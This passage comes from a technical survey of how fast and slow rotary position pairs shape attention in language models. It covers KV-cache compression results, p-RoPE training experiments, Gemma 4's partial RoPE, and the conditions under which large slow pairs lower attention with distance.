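The averaging gives more weight to slow pairs. Mukherjee (2026) shows in *Precomputing the Future-Offset Average in TriAttention* that it amounts to multiplying each pair by a fixed weight. In a fast pair, the 17 distances correspond to angles all around the circle, so the terms being averaged largely cancel and the weight is small. In a slow pair, most of the angles are close together, so the weight stays large.

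On AIME25, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B solved 40.8% with its full cache, averaged over eight attempts per problem. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, it solved 32.9% using *TriAttention* and 17.5% using R-KV, an earlier method that ranks keys by the attention they get from recent queries and penalises near-duplicates. Removing the cosine estimate from *TriAttention* lowered the score to 21.2%. This drop of more than ten points suggests that the centres carry useful information about future attention.

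Later results weaken that reading. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Random Attention*, kept the prompt and chose at random what else to delete, separately in each head. Across four models and six reasoning tasks, random deletion did about as well as *TriAttention*. On competition problems from AIME 2025 and 2026, Qwen3-4B solved 61.0% with random deletion, 59.2% with *TriAttention* and 49.4% with R-KV.

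*TriAttention*'s advantage over R-KV on AIME25 could come from the prompt, which *TriAttention* always keeps and R-KV does not. But when Wang and colleagues made R-KV keep the prompt in four comparisons on other tests, its accuracy never rose by more than 1.9 points. A method can evidently beat R-KV by a wide margin without any information about distance, so the advantage on AIME25 is weak evidence that the distance curve is useful. The ablation is also weak evidence, because it shows only that ranking keys by the cosine estimate works better than ranking them by length, and random deletion might have done better than length too.

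Wang and colleagues also ran a test in which the text mentions a passcode once and the model needs it much later. The model reproduced the passcode in 83.6% of cases with R-KV, 1.6% with *TriAttention*, and none with random deletion. *TriAttention* bases its estimate on the average query, so it cannot account for the one unusual query that needs the passcode.

### Centre and remainder

The passcode test points to the part of the score that the centres leave out. Write each query before rotation as its centre plus a remainder, q = q̄ + q̃, and each key as k = k̄ + k̃. Let S_Δ(q, k) stand for the score of query q with key k at distance Δ. Scores of this kind add up in the same way as ordinary products, so the full score splits exactly into four parts:

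S_Δ(q, k) = S_Δ(q̄, k̄) + S_Δ(q̃, k̄) + S_Δ(q̄, k̃) + S_Δ(q̃, k̃)

| Part | What it depends on besides distance |
|---|---|
| S_Δ(q̄, k̄) | Nothing |
| S_Δ(q̃, k̄) | The query's token |
| S_Δ(q̄, k̃) | The key's token |
| S_Δ(q̃, k̃) | Both tokens |

S_Δ(q̄, k̄), the part with both centres, is the distance curve, and the other three parts make up the token-specific remainder. S_Δ(q̃, k̄) changes the weighting of near and far tokens from query to query, but for a given query it is the same for all keys at the same distance. S_Δ(q̄, k̃) favours certain keys for nearly every query. Only S_Δ(q̃, k̃) can match a particular query to a particular key, which is necessary for answering a question about a passcode. The reconstruction test uses only the distance curve, while the cosine estimate for cache compression also includes S_Δ(q̄, k̃) because it uses the actual keys.

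*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) analyses a head of this type, in which queries and keys share a common vector and the rest averages to zero. The head's score, averaged over the content of the text, depends only on the distance between tokens. This result does not limit how far the score for any one pair of tokens can differ from the average.

The score can also be divided by position instead of by token. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) separates the score two tokens would have at distance zero from the change caused by distance, and treats the distance-zero score as content. This works well for measuring how much a head's weights let it respond to position. It is less suited to studying massive values, because a large constant in a slow pair would count as content even if it were the same for every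 token.

The apostrophe head has such a constant. In a long text, the centre of its keys in pair 118 is practically the ordinary key, (11.2, −3.5), and the centre of its queries is the ordinary query. The part with both centres is −5.3 at short range for every key, including the first token's. The remainder of the first token's key is (−2.5, 1.3) − (11.2, −3.5) = (−13.7, 4.8), and its product with the query centre is 110.4, or 6.9 after division by 16. The head's entire preference for the first token in this pair therefore comes from S_Δ(q̄, k̃), not from the distance curve.

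## What fast and slow rotary pairs do

The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B uses a slow pair for its default behaviour and fast pairs to detect a token exactly one position back. Barbero and colleagues propose that models generally use fast pairs for position and slow pairs for content, which they call semantics. If this is right, the massive values that Jin and colleagues found in slow pairs mark the channels where a model compares what tokens mean. Proofs and experiments support the claim about fast pairs well, but the claim about slow pairs rests largely on the size of their values, which is weaker evidence.

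### Where Gemma 7B has its largest pairs

Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each of Gemma 7B's 128 pairs, separately for queries and keys. They used ten quotations from Shakespeare and averaged over the 16 heads in each layer. Slow pairs were much longer than the others throughout the network, but some fast pairs were also long in the first and last layers.

The queries showed nearly the same pattern for Italian, Chinese, Python code and sums of large integers. The value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, did not. Barbero and colleagues conclude that RoPE causes the pattern, and that training pushed the lengths of the faster pairs towards zero because they were of little use to most heads.

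Llama 3.1 8B also favours slow pairs. Its large pairs begin at about pair 40 of 64, where the RoPE formula with a base of 500,000 gives a speed of roughly 0.0003 radians per token (the paper says 0.0001). In Gemma 7B, with a base of 10,000, they begin at a speed of about 0.0006 radians per token. These speeds differ by a factor of about two, although the bases differ by a factor of 50, so a pair's speed seems to matter more than its place in the order.

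Layer averages hide large differences between heads. In Gemma's first layer, heads 5 and 8 have unusually large fast pairs, especially in the keys. In head 5 each token attends to itself, and in head 8 each token attends to the one before it. Large fast pairs reliably indicated such positional heads elsewhere too. The last layers of both Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B contain a head with large fast pairs in which tokens attend to themselves. Barbero and colleagues don't know what purpose this head serves, since it does much the same as the residual stream, and suggest it may be a training "bug".

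### How a head picks out the previous token

Fast pairs are poorly suited to comparing content. Suppose a query and a key have the same direction in pair 0 before rotation. If the key is 12 tokens back, the cosine of the angle between them after rotation is 0.84, and the match raises the score. If the key is 10 tokens back, the cosine is −0.84, and the match lowers the score by the same amount.

This sensitivity becomes useful when the vectors hardly vary from token to token. Suppose every query in a head is the same vector before rotation, and every key is that vector turned forward by one step of RoPE. Then φ_j = −θ_j in every pair, and the score formula becomes

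s(Δ) = Σ_j A_j cos(θ_j(Δ − 1)),  with A_j = |q_j| |k_j| / √d

At a distance of one token, every cosine equals 1. For a head with 128 pairs and a base of 10,000, as in Gemma 7B, the cosines at some other distances are:

| Tokens back | Pair 0 | Pair 1 | Pair 10 | Pair 118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.77 | −0.98 | 1.00 |
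| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.84 | 1.00 |

Pair 0 alone can hardly distinguish the previous token from the one 45 tokens back, because the 44 radians between them are almost exactly seven full turns. Pair 1 rotates slightly more slowly, so over the same gap it ends up pointing nearly the opposite way. Several fast pairs with different speeds therefore line up at one distance but not at most others.

Pair 118 is of no practical use for favoring the previous token over the current one. Putting the previous token's score 5 points above the current token's would require an A of about 11 in pair 0, but more than 200 million in pair 118.

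Barbero and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.3) that, for any maximum text length, a head built this way can bring the previous token's share of attention as close to 100% as desired if its vectors are long enough. Without the extra step, the keys equal the queries and each token attends to itself instead.

A head without positional encoding can do neither (their Proposition 5.2). The proof uses a three-token text, a start marker followed by the same word twice. In the first layer, the two copies of the word have the same vector and therefore the same key. The second copy's query gives both the same score, so neither can get more than half of the attention.

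This proof covers only a single head in isolation. In later layers, the two copies can have different vectors, because the second copy has attended to one more token than the first. A deeper NoPE model can recover position this way. But Gemma's previous-token head is in the first layer, where the proof applies.

The real head loosely resembles the construction. For the seven tokens the researchers list, the previous token's score is between 13.7 and 35.3, which is at least 10.6 higher than the token's score with itself. The previous token therefore gets at least about 40,000 times as much weight. But these scores are only 18–45% of the upper bound set by the lengths of the query and key, whereas a perfect copy of the construction would reach 100%. Barbero and colleagues expected a looser fit than in heads where tokens attend to themselves, because the weights have to reproduce one step of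 rotation in every pair.

### Heads that attend at a fixed distance

Previous-token heads produce one type of diagonal stripe in attention maps, a pattern that *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* examines. The researchers looked for heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that gave, on average, at least 10% of their attention to the token at one fixed distance. They used 500 texts of 6,000 tokens and left out the first four positions, which often act as attention sinks. All three models had such heads, at distances of zero to four tokens.

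The stripes persisted when the researchers replaced the texts with random tokens. Average attention at the fixed distance generally stayed about the same or rose. These heads therefore depend very little on the text's content, which fits their nearly constant queries and keys.

To find out which pairs matter, the researchers divided the 64 pairs into fast, medium and slow bands. They then left six pairs of one band unrotated and measured the attention at the fixed distance again. Stopping the rotation of fast pairs reduced this attention in all three models. Stopping medium pairs had a milder effect, and stopping slow pairs had the least.

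This is good evidence that these heads need fast pairs, but the result for slow pairs was almost inevitable. In Llama 3, the fastest pair in the slow band turns by about 0.0002 radians per token, or roughly one radian over the whole text, so leaving it unrotated barely changes its contribution at a distance of four tokens, however large that contribution is. The test shows that the heads do not rely on the rotation of slow pairs, but a slow pair could still add a lot to their scores.

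A second test used heads that favour distances of 500 to 5,000 tokens. Their stripes are faint, and the threshold was 0.1% of attention, a few times what a token would get if attention were uniform. One such head, in the first layer of Qwen2.5, favours the token 937 positions back. The fast band again mattered most in both models with such heads, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, although slow pairs might seem better suited to long distances.

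Attention needs fast pairs to single out an exact position, however far back it is. The construction for the previous token shows why. Setting φ_j = −937θ_j makes every cosine equal to 1 at a distance of 937 tokens. At 936 tokens, a slow pair still has a cosine of almost exactly 1, while the cosine for pair 0 is 0.54.

The same study proves that a small two-layer transformer can learn a previous-token head through ordinary training. The task is to work out a rule from examples of inputs paired with answers and apply it to a new input. In the first layer, each answer attends to the input just before it. The second layer finds the earlier input that matches the new one and copies its answer. The proof assumes that the cosines of the rotary pairs used for position add up to nearly a single spike, and that the rotary pairs used for content are all slow. The second assumption comes from Barbero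 and colleagues, so the proof is not independent evidence for it.

### Wide windows use slower pairs

Slower pairs become useful when the model only needs to find an approximate position. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *AdaRoPE* with a synthetic task. The model has to determine whether the one special token in a sequence of identical background tokens lies inside a certain window. They trained one-layer, one-head transformers on windows of different widths.

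Each model relied on only a few of its pairs, and which ones depended on the window's width. With a window of one token, fast pairs contributed most to the scores. As the window widened to 32, 128 and 512 tokens, the fast pairs contributed less and slower pairs came to contribute the most.

One example shows how a pair's speed relates to the width of the window. A head with eight channels has four pairs, which turn by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token if the base is 10,000. For a window of 32 tokens, the model mainly used the second pair, whose cosine stays positive for half a turn, or about 31 tokens.

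Wang, Zheng and colleagues also prove a bound on the average frequency of the pairs, weighted by how much each can contribute. To solve the task, a head needs an average of at least

C / (rW/2 + 1)

where W is the window's width, rW/2 is the width of the zone on each side where the answer may be ambiguous, and C does not depend on W or r. The narrower this zone is, the faster the pairs have to turn. A NoPE head has an average frequency of zero and therefore cannot solve the task.

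The paper also gives an upper bound, but it is not very informative about ordinary RoPE because it includes an additional constant whenever any pair turns faster than π/(W + 1) radians per token. Pair 0 does so for every window of four tokens or more. The evidence that wide windows favour slow pairs therefore comes mainly from the experiment.

This result complicates the division between position and content. The task depends only on a token's position, yet with a wide window the model solves it mainly with slower pairs. A pair's speed limits how precisely it can locate a token, but a slow pair can still carry rough information about position.

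Larger models also benefit when each head has its own rotary speeds. Wang, Zheng and colleagues made the frequencies learnable in each head and also let each head scale its scores with the length of the text. On a model with 430 million parameters, this reduced the training loss from 2.692 to 2.663. When all heads shared one set of learned frequencies, the loss was 2.685, which removed most of the gain. Training sped up the fast pairs in one head that used them and slowed down the slow pairs in another head that used those.

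### The argument that slow pairs carry content

A head that attends to a certain kind of content should do so at any distance. If it attends to names, for example, it should score a name about the same whether the name is 50 or 500 tokens back. A slow pair comes close to this. Pair 118 in Gemma 7B turns by 0.2 radians over 1,000 tokens, so a perfect match at that distance still adds 98% as much to the attention score as it would at distance zero.

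Barbero and colleagues use this argument to explain why developers raise the base for longer texts. With a base of 10,000, the slowest of 64 pairs would complete 2.4 turns over a context of 128,000 tokens, so a match could raise or lower a token's score depending on its position. With a base of 500,000, the same pair makes only about a twentieth of a turn.

However, a larger base only postpones the problem. They prove in Theorem 6.1 that a head with a single rotary pair cannot reliably attend to a target token if the text is long enough. The proof uses the fact that RoPE's frequencies never divide a full circle evenly, so the rotation eventually comes arbitrarily close to every angle. A token with a positive score at one position therefore has a negative score at some other position, and vice versa. In a long enough text, one can rearrange the tokens so that another token scores higher than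 the target, which then gets at most half of the attention.

The theorem does not give the required text length. A match with φ_j = 0 starts to lower the score after a quarter turn. Pair 118 takes nearly all of Gemma 7B's context to turn that far, and the slowest pair in a 128-channel head with a base of 500,000 takes about 650,000 tokens. The proof also covers only one pair, whereas real heads have dozens. Barbero and colleagues consider the simple case informative because the large components are often concentrated in a single pair.

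An unrotated pair avoids this problem because its contribution is the same at every distance. Together, the theorems suggest a compromise in which only the fast pairs rotate, so that heads can use them to find positions and use the slow pairs to match content at any distance.

### Training with slow pairs unrotated

Barbero and colleagues call this compromise p-RoPE, where p is the fraction of pairs that still rotate, starting from the fastest. They trained models with Gemma's two-billion-parameter design from scratch on English Wikipedia and, separately, on FlanV2, a collection of instructions. Each model trained for 10,000 steps on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The researchers then measured perplexity on held-out text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better:

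| Pairs that rotate | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All, base 10,000 | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| All, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
| Fastest 75% | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Slowest 75% | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Fastest 25% | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| None (NoPE) | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |

Leaving the slowest quarter of the rotary pairs unrotated lowered perplexity on Wikipedia by 0.0213, or about 0.5%, which is roughly a nineteenth of the difference between RoPE and NoPE. On FlanV2 the improvement was almost zero, at 0.0007. The paper reports one figure for each setting and does not measure how much results would vary across repeated training runs.

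Later results make it more likely that the small gain is real. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared RoPE with partial RoPE, which they credit to Barbero and colleagues, in four models of 430 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Training loss was 0.006 to 0.012 lower with partial RoPE in all four models. Average accuracy on seven language tests rose in two and fell in the other two.

The result for the slowest 75% is hard to reconcile with the claim about fast pairs. In that model, the fastest quarter of the pairs did not rotate, and the fastest remaining pair turned by about 0.1 radians per token. A shift of one token from perfect alignment therefore lowers that pair's cosine by about 0.005, compared with 0.46 for pair 0. To separate neighbouring tokens equally well, a previous-token head would need a product of query and key lengths about 90 times as large. Yet the model did slightly better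 than full RoPE on Wikipedia and only slightly worse on FlanV2. Rotating the fastest pairs makes it easy to build precise positional heads, but a model can evidently predict text about as well without rotating them.

Medium-speed pairs appear to matter more than their size suggests. Reducing the share of rotated pairs from 75% to 25% stops those that turn by between about 0.1 and 0.001 radians per token, and raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 4.4414 to 4.5302. That increase is four times as large as the reduction from leaving the slowest quarter unrotated. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that the medium-speed pairs in Gemma 7B are small on average but not zero, and could play a role.

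Khan and colleagues found that rotating 10% of channels was sufficient. That may be close to the minimum, since their models that rotated only 4% had clearly worse perplexity.

These experiments show that a model loses little if its slow pairs do not rotate, but they do not show what those pairs carry. One would expect this result if the slow pairs match content, but also if they hold a constant that the softmax cancels. Barbero and colleagues also did not test the benefit they most expected from p-RoPE, which was better performance on very long texts. They trained and tested at 8,192 tokens and said they lacked the resources to use longer texts.

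### Unrotated channels in released models

The "proportional" RoPE in Gemma 4's global attention layers is p-RoPE. According to Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), these layers use p = 0.25 and a base of one million. The local layers, which cover only nearby tokens, use ordinary RoPE with a base of 10,000. Most models in the family have five local layers for every global one.

Google's model card for *Gemma 4 31B* says that global layers use p-RoPE, together with unified keys and values, "to optimize memory for long contexts". The technical report also presents p-RoPE in its discussion of long-context efficiency. In most Gemma 4 models, the global layers reuse their keys as values, and the report says that the design reduces these layers' cache memory by 37.5%.

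p-RoPE probably makes the 37.5% saving possible by leaving some key channels unrotated, so the cache can store them once for both keys and values. Take a head with 100 key channels and 100 value channels, where the values equal the keys before rotation. If p-RoPE rotates 25 of the key channels, the other 75 are identical to their value channels and can be stored once. The cache needs both the rotated and unrotated versions of the remaining 25, so it holds 75 + 25 + 25 = 125 numbers instead of 200, which is 37.5% fewer. With full RoPE, every key channel would differ from its value channel, so this sharing would save nothing.

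Gemma 4 also goes much further than the 0.75 setting that worked best in the 2024 experiment. The slowest pair that still rotates moves by about 0.03 radians per token, so it completes a turn in roughly 200 tokens. A global layer therefore has no rotary pairs slow enough to encode rough position over thousands of tokens.

When Barbero and colleagues rotated only a quarter of the pairs in every layer, the model got worse. In Gemma 4, by contrast, the local layers keep full RoPE and can supply precise positions. Google's choice shows that a strong model can work with three quarters of the channels in its global layers unrotated, but it doesn't test whether those channels carry content, and Google doesn't claim that it does.

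### Does a large slow pair carry content?

The average length of a pair includes any component that is constant across tokens, and such a component carries no information about content. If queries and keys in Gemma 7B are as concentrated around fixed centres as those in Qwen3-8B, these centres may account for much of the length that Barbero and colleagues measured in Gemma's slow pairs.

An invented example with two kinds of token shows how length can mislead. The keys differ between the two kinds in both pairs, and neither pair rotates noticeably:

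| Pair | Key for a name | Key for a verb | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 10.05 |
| Y | (0, 3) | (0, −3) | 3 |

With a query of (0, 1) in both pairs, the scores for a name and a verb differ by 2 in pair X and by 6 in pair Y, before division by √d. Pair Y does more to distinguish content, although it is less than a third as long. But if the query in pair X is (0, 10), the difference in that pair grows to 20, because a large query component can amplify a small difference between keys. Size can therefore affect how much a pair distinguishes content, but judging this also requires knowing how the vectors vary and which directions they point.

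The other observations about Gemma also do not show whether these channels match content or add a constant offset. Either kind of channel could have the same average size in Italian and in Python code. The absence of the pattern in value vectors suggests that RoPE influences where the large components occur, but it does not show what those components do.

The one slow pair that Barbero and colleagues analyse in detail, pair 118 in the apostrophe head, only distinguishes the first token from the others. They describe it as a semantic channel, but this distinction has more to do with position than with meaning. Large slow pairs can also make scores depend on distance.

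Fast pairs can also carry information about content. To detect an apostrophe directly before the current token, the same head needs keys whose fast pairs differ between apostrophes and other tokens. Rotation does not prevent this. The target is always one step away, so the rotation angle between query and key is always the same. A fast pair can therefore match content at a fixed distance, while a slow pair can do so over a wide range of distances.

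A direct test would measure how much a pair's contribution changes when only the tokens change, and how much it changes when only the distance changes. If a slow pair carries content, its contribution should vary with the tokens, and how it varies should depend on the query. A pair that favours the same keys for every query would meet the first condition but not the second. Pair 118 behaves this way for all ordinary queries.

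## Slow pairs that lower attention with distance

Jonasson (2025) attributes large slow pairs to position rather than content, because most of them contribute less to a distant token's score than to a nearby token's in the three models studied. Jonasson calls these pairs rotary offset features.

A pair counts as a rotary offset feature if its average contribution is no higher at any distance within the context than at distance zero. The definition covers only S_Δ(q̄, k̄), the part of the score that comes from the mean query and mean key, so individual tokens may not follow this pattern.

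### Conditions on speed and angle

Only some pairs can behave this way. Write θ for the pair's speed, P for the context length and φ for its starting angle, which is the direction of the mean query minus that of the mean key, taken between 0 and 2π. The pair contributes

A cos(φ + θΔ),  with A = |q̄| |k̄| / √d

As the distance Δ grows from 0 to P, the angle moves from φ to φ + Pθ. If φ is between π and 2π, the cosine rises as soon as the rotation begins, and the pair fails. If φ is between 0 and π, the cosine stays at or below its starting value until the angle reaches 2π − φ. The whole movement has to fit into that range:

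φ + Pθ ≤ 2π − φ,  so  φ ≤ π − Pθ/2

Since φ can't be negative, this is possible only if θ ≤ 2π/P, which means the pair makes at most one full turn within the context.

Jonasson states the angle condition as a lower bound, with φ above π + Pθ/2. This is the same condition for an angle measured in the opposite direction, which rotation reduces instead of increasing. The bound is correct only if rotation reduces the angle, but one equation in the paper has the opposite sign, so that rotation increases it. With that sign, a pair that met the bound would contribute more at a distance than at distance zero.

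Liu and colleagues had already used the speed limit in 2023 to identify the 18 pairs in Llama 2 that never complete a turn during training. Li describes these pairs as more prone to instability on longer texts. Jonasson reached the same limit independently and used it to predict where the large values are.

Phi-1 has 16 rotary pairs and a context of 2,048 tokens. By the frequency formula, pair 10 turns 6.48 radians over the context, slightly more than the 6.28 in a full turn. The paper prints 6.38, which leads to the same conclusion. Pairs 11 to 15 are slow enough to stay under a full turn, and the largest key lengths in Phi-1 do increase sharply between pairs 10 and 11.

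| Pair | Turn over 2,048 tokens | Largest permitted φ | Fall from the starting value at that φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 371° | None | – |
| 11 | 209° | 76° | 1.25 A |
| 12 | 117° | 121° | 0.48 A |
| 13 | 66° | 147° | 0.16 A |
| 14 | 37° | 161° | 0.05 A |
| 15 | 21° | 170° | 0.02 A |

At a pair's largest permitted angle, its contribution falls until halfway through the context, then rises back to its starting value at the end. For pairs 14 and 15, the fall is so small that the contribution is nearly constant, and the softmax cancels most of it. These two pairs can meet the definition while having very little effect on how attention changes with distance, unless A is extremely large.

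### Pair 12 in one head of Phi-1

In the head that Jonasson examines most closely, pair 12 contributes about −35 to the attention score at distance zero, before division by √64 = 8. The mean query and mean key point in largely opposite directions, and the contribution stays negative over the whole context.

The angle condition sets a minimum for how far the contribution falls from its value at distance zero. With φ at 121° or less, the cosine starts at −0.52 or higher, so a starting value of −35 requires |q̄| |k̄| to be at least 67. The contribution then drops to −67 or lower at some distance beyond 1,000 tokens. After division by 8, the drop is at least 4. Without pair 12, the weight of an ordinary token at that distance, relative to a nearby one, would be more than 50 times as large.

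This could help a head that looks for nearby tokens. As distance grows, the head's fast pairs repeatedly come partly back into alignment, and one large slow pair can lower all the resulting distant peaks at once. But this works only over long ranges. With φ at the 121° limit, pair 12 would lower the score of a token 45 positions back by only 0.3.

Pair 12 also separates two attention sinks from the other tokens. Of the more than 800 keys in the text, only theirs have a positive product with the query in this pair.

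### How many large pairs meet the conditions

Jonasson tested both conditions on the keys of Phi-1, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Each pair in each head counts separately, and a pair is an outlier if its average length exceeds a threshold of 6, 9 or 12. The last three columns give the share of outliers that meet each condition:

| Model (share of all pairs that are slow enough) | Threshold | Outliers | Slow enough | Meet the angle condition | Meet it with 0.1 radians of leeway |
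|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 (31%) | 6 | 634 | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| | 9 | 252 | 99% | 94% | 98% |
| | 12 | 46 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B (28%) | 6 | 1,242 | 95% | 72% | 84% |
| | 9 | 730 | 100% | 79% | 94% |
| | 12 | 180 | 100% | 79% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (28%) | 6 | 640 | 92% | 66% | 84% |
| | 9 | 464 | 100% | 68% | 94% |
| | 12 | 352 | 100% | 74% | 97% |

Fewer than a third of the pairs are slow enough, yet they include 92–100% of the outliers. The result for angle is weaker, but the share of slow outliers that meet the angle condition is still well above chance. That condition permits roughly 35% of all angles, so about a third of the slow outliers would meet it if their angles were random.

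DeepSeek's 640 outliers correspond to only 40 distinct pairs because all 16 query heads in a layer share one rotary key, which the table counts 16 times.

These percentages measure recall, the share of outliers that the conditions capture, and they show that a large pair is almost certainly slow. The paper does not report precision, the share of qualifying pairs that are outliers, but for the speed condition it can be calculated from the table. A slow pair is usually not large. Phi-1 has 3,840 pairs slow enough to qualify across its heads, and about 615 of them (16%) exceed the lowest threshold. The figure is about 15% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 6% for Llama-2-7B.

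The cutoff also depends on P. Jonasson sets P to the configured context length, as a stand-in for the length of text the model learned from. If the relevant length for Phi-1 were 1,024 tokens, pairs 9 and 10 would also qualify, although neither has the large values of the slower pairs.

Most outliers that miss the angle condition miss it narrowly. In Jonasson's plots, large pairs cluster around the limit, on both sides. Jonasson takes this as strong evidence for the bound, but there is another possible explanation. At φ = π − Pθ/2, the query and key are exactly opposite halfway through the context, which keeps the pair's highest contribution over the whole context as low as possible. Training would favour the same angle if the pair served to keep the scores of all ordinary tokens low, near and far, so that a few special tokens stand out. The fall with distance would then be a side effect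 of the rotation.

### The "semantic" pair in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues published vectors for the apostrophe head, so a fourth model can be checked. They describe pair 118 in this head as a semantic channel, but it meets both of Jonasson's conditions.

Over 8,192 tokens, pair 118 rotates by 1.68 radians, or 96 degrees. The ordinary query (−4.1, 11.3) points at 110 degrees and the ordinary key (11.2, −3.5) at −17 degrees, so the angle φ between them is 127 degrees. This is close to the limit of 180 − 96/2 = 132 degrees. Jonasson's outliers are also close to their limits.

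The pair's contribution to an ordinary token's score is lowest about 4,500 tokens back and partly recovers at greater distances. At that lowest point, the pair alone reduces a token's weight by a factor of about 32 compared with a token right next to the query. The same pair favours the first token by a factor of about 1,000, so although it lowers attention with distance in this head, its main effect is to single out the first token.

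### Later evidence on speed

Later studies examine which speeds matter but not the starting angle. Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, located the largest pair in five pretrained models. For each head, they found the pair that was most often the largest in the key vectors, and then averaged its number over all heads and layers. The frequency formula shows how far a pair at that position turns over the training length:

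| Model | Base | Training length | Average position of the largest pair | Turn over the training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 10,000 | 8K | 116.7 of 128 | 1.85 radians |
| Llama 2 | 10,000 | 4K | 53.5 of 64 | 1.85 radians |
| Llama 3 | 500,000 | 8K | 43.4 of 64 | 1.1 radians |
| Phi-3 | 1,000,000 | 8K | 36.7 of 64 | 3.0 radians |
| Qwen3 | 1,000,000 | 40K | 51.0 of 64 | 0.7 radians |

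All five are well within Jonasson's limit of 6.28 radians. Oka and colleagues instead explain the position by the speed that makes cos(θΔ) vary most over the training length. They find that the variance peaks when the pair turns by 3.66 radians, or 0.58 of a turn, over that length. This predicts pair 49 for Llama 2, while the observed position is 53.5. Because each pair turns more slowly than the one before it, the observed position corresponds to only half the predicted rotation. In Qwen3, the observed rotation is less than a fifth of the predicted one.

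The small models they trained themselves fit less well. With texts of 2,048 tokens and a base of 500,000, the average position was pair 16.6 of 64, which makes about 11 full turns over that length. We can't tell from an average over heads whether this breaks Jonasson's limit, because a mix of heads with large fast pairs and heads with large slow pairs could give the same average.

They also stopped the slowest pairs from rotating in models that had already finished training. In Llama 2, stopping the slowest 10% of pairs raised perplexity from 2.54 to 2.58, while stopping the slowest 25% raised it to more than 100, so the model depends on the rotation of some slow pairs. Over the 4,096-token test texts, pairs in the slowest 10% normally turn by about one radian at most, while the fastest pair in the slowest 25% turns by about four. The slowest 25% include the position where Llama 2's largest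 pairs are, on average, but they did not test those pairs separately.

In *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, Shi, Yin and Li (2026) give stronger evidence for a boundary at one full turn. They used two interventions on the attention scores of one head at a time. The first removes a pair's contribution, and the second keeps the contribution but stops the rotation. They measured how much each intervention changed the attention weights after the softmax, so a constant that a pair adds to all of a query's scores does not affect the result.

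They trained three models with 380 million parameters and 32 rotary pairs per head. In each one, a narrow band of pairs stood out in both measurements:

| Training length | Base | First pair that does not complete a turn | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 10,000 | 21 | 21–22 |
| 2,048 | 1,000,000 | 14 | 14–15 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 23 | About 24 |

The band moved with the cutoff when the researchers changed either the base or the training length. This supports Jonasson's speed condition, although the band marks pairs that strongly influence attention, which are not necessarily the largest pairs.

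Shi and colleagues then stopped the rotation of pairs 21 and 22 in the first model, without retraining it. Average accuracy on tasks that require finding information in a text fell from 27.7% to 21.6%, and accuracy on one of these tasks, FDA, fell from 17.6% to 2.2%. Accuracy on short commonsense questions hardly changed. Stopping the rotation of other neighbouring pairs caused no comparable drop on the longest tasks.

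A model trained with these rotations evidently relies on them, but a model can also learn to do without them. When the researchers trained a new model in which pairs 21 to 31 never rotated, it scored 30.2% on the same retrieval tasks, slightly better than the original. Barbero and colleagues also found a small effect when they trained models without rotation in the slowest quarter of pairs.

Training length may matter mainly because it limits how far apart related tokens can be. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* proposes that models tend to use speeds that match the width W of the dependencies in their data, meaning the greatest distance at which tokens carry information about each other. It considers only speeds at which a pair makes at most half a turn over that width, because past half a turn the cosine rises again and two distances can give the same value. Among these speeds, the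 fastest separates distances best on average, so the optimum is π/W.

*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* reports a test of this on small two-layer networks. They were trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, divided into blocks whose tokens share a hidden value. The task was always to recall the token 16 positions back, and only the block length B varied, from 32 to 2,048 tokens. The average speed of the pairs the networks used was about 3.02/B, close to the predicted π/B. For blocks of 32 tokens, a pair at this speed makes about 60 turns over the sequence.

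On such data, the pairs that contribute most rotate far too fast to be rotary offset features, even though the sequence is long. Jonasson's speed condition may therefore hold in language models partly because ordinary text has dependencies at all distances up to the training length. The block task is much simpler than language, but 12-layer models trained on school mathematics problems showed the same tendency: when the problems had more steps, and so longer dependencies, the pairs that contributed most were slower.

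### Position and content among the slow pairs

The pairs in the band at the cutoff are slow but depend strongly on rotation, so they don't fit a division into fast positional pairs and slow semantic pairs. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* also objects to that division, because even the slowest pairs change the score with distance.

The content interpretation fits the very slowest pairs better. In Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, Shi and colleagues found heads in which removing a pair slower than the band changed attention substantially, while stopping its rotation had much less effect. These pairs distinguish between tokens almost regardless of distance. The effect was strongest in heads that attend to the passage containing the answer to a question, which suggests that the pairs help match content. This is not proof, because a pair that only separates an attention sink from all other tokens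 would also change attention when removed and be insensitive to rotation.

Similarly, the 15 slowest of Mistral-7B's 64 pairs account for most of the score between a query and a distant key, according to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026). Their share is two and a half times what it would be if all pairs contributed equally, and it is the same at every distance. These are roughly the pairs that turn by less than a radian over the model's 32K training range, so they can match a query to a key almost equally well anywhere in the text.

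However, a large component common to all keys would also give the slowest pairs a high and steady share. Another experiment in the same paper shows that retrieving distant text requires keys that differ from token to token. When all the digits of a code shared a single key, the model attended to the right place but could not read the code. The experiment does not show which pairs hold the differences between keys.

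## Attention sinks and the failure on long inputs

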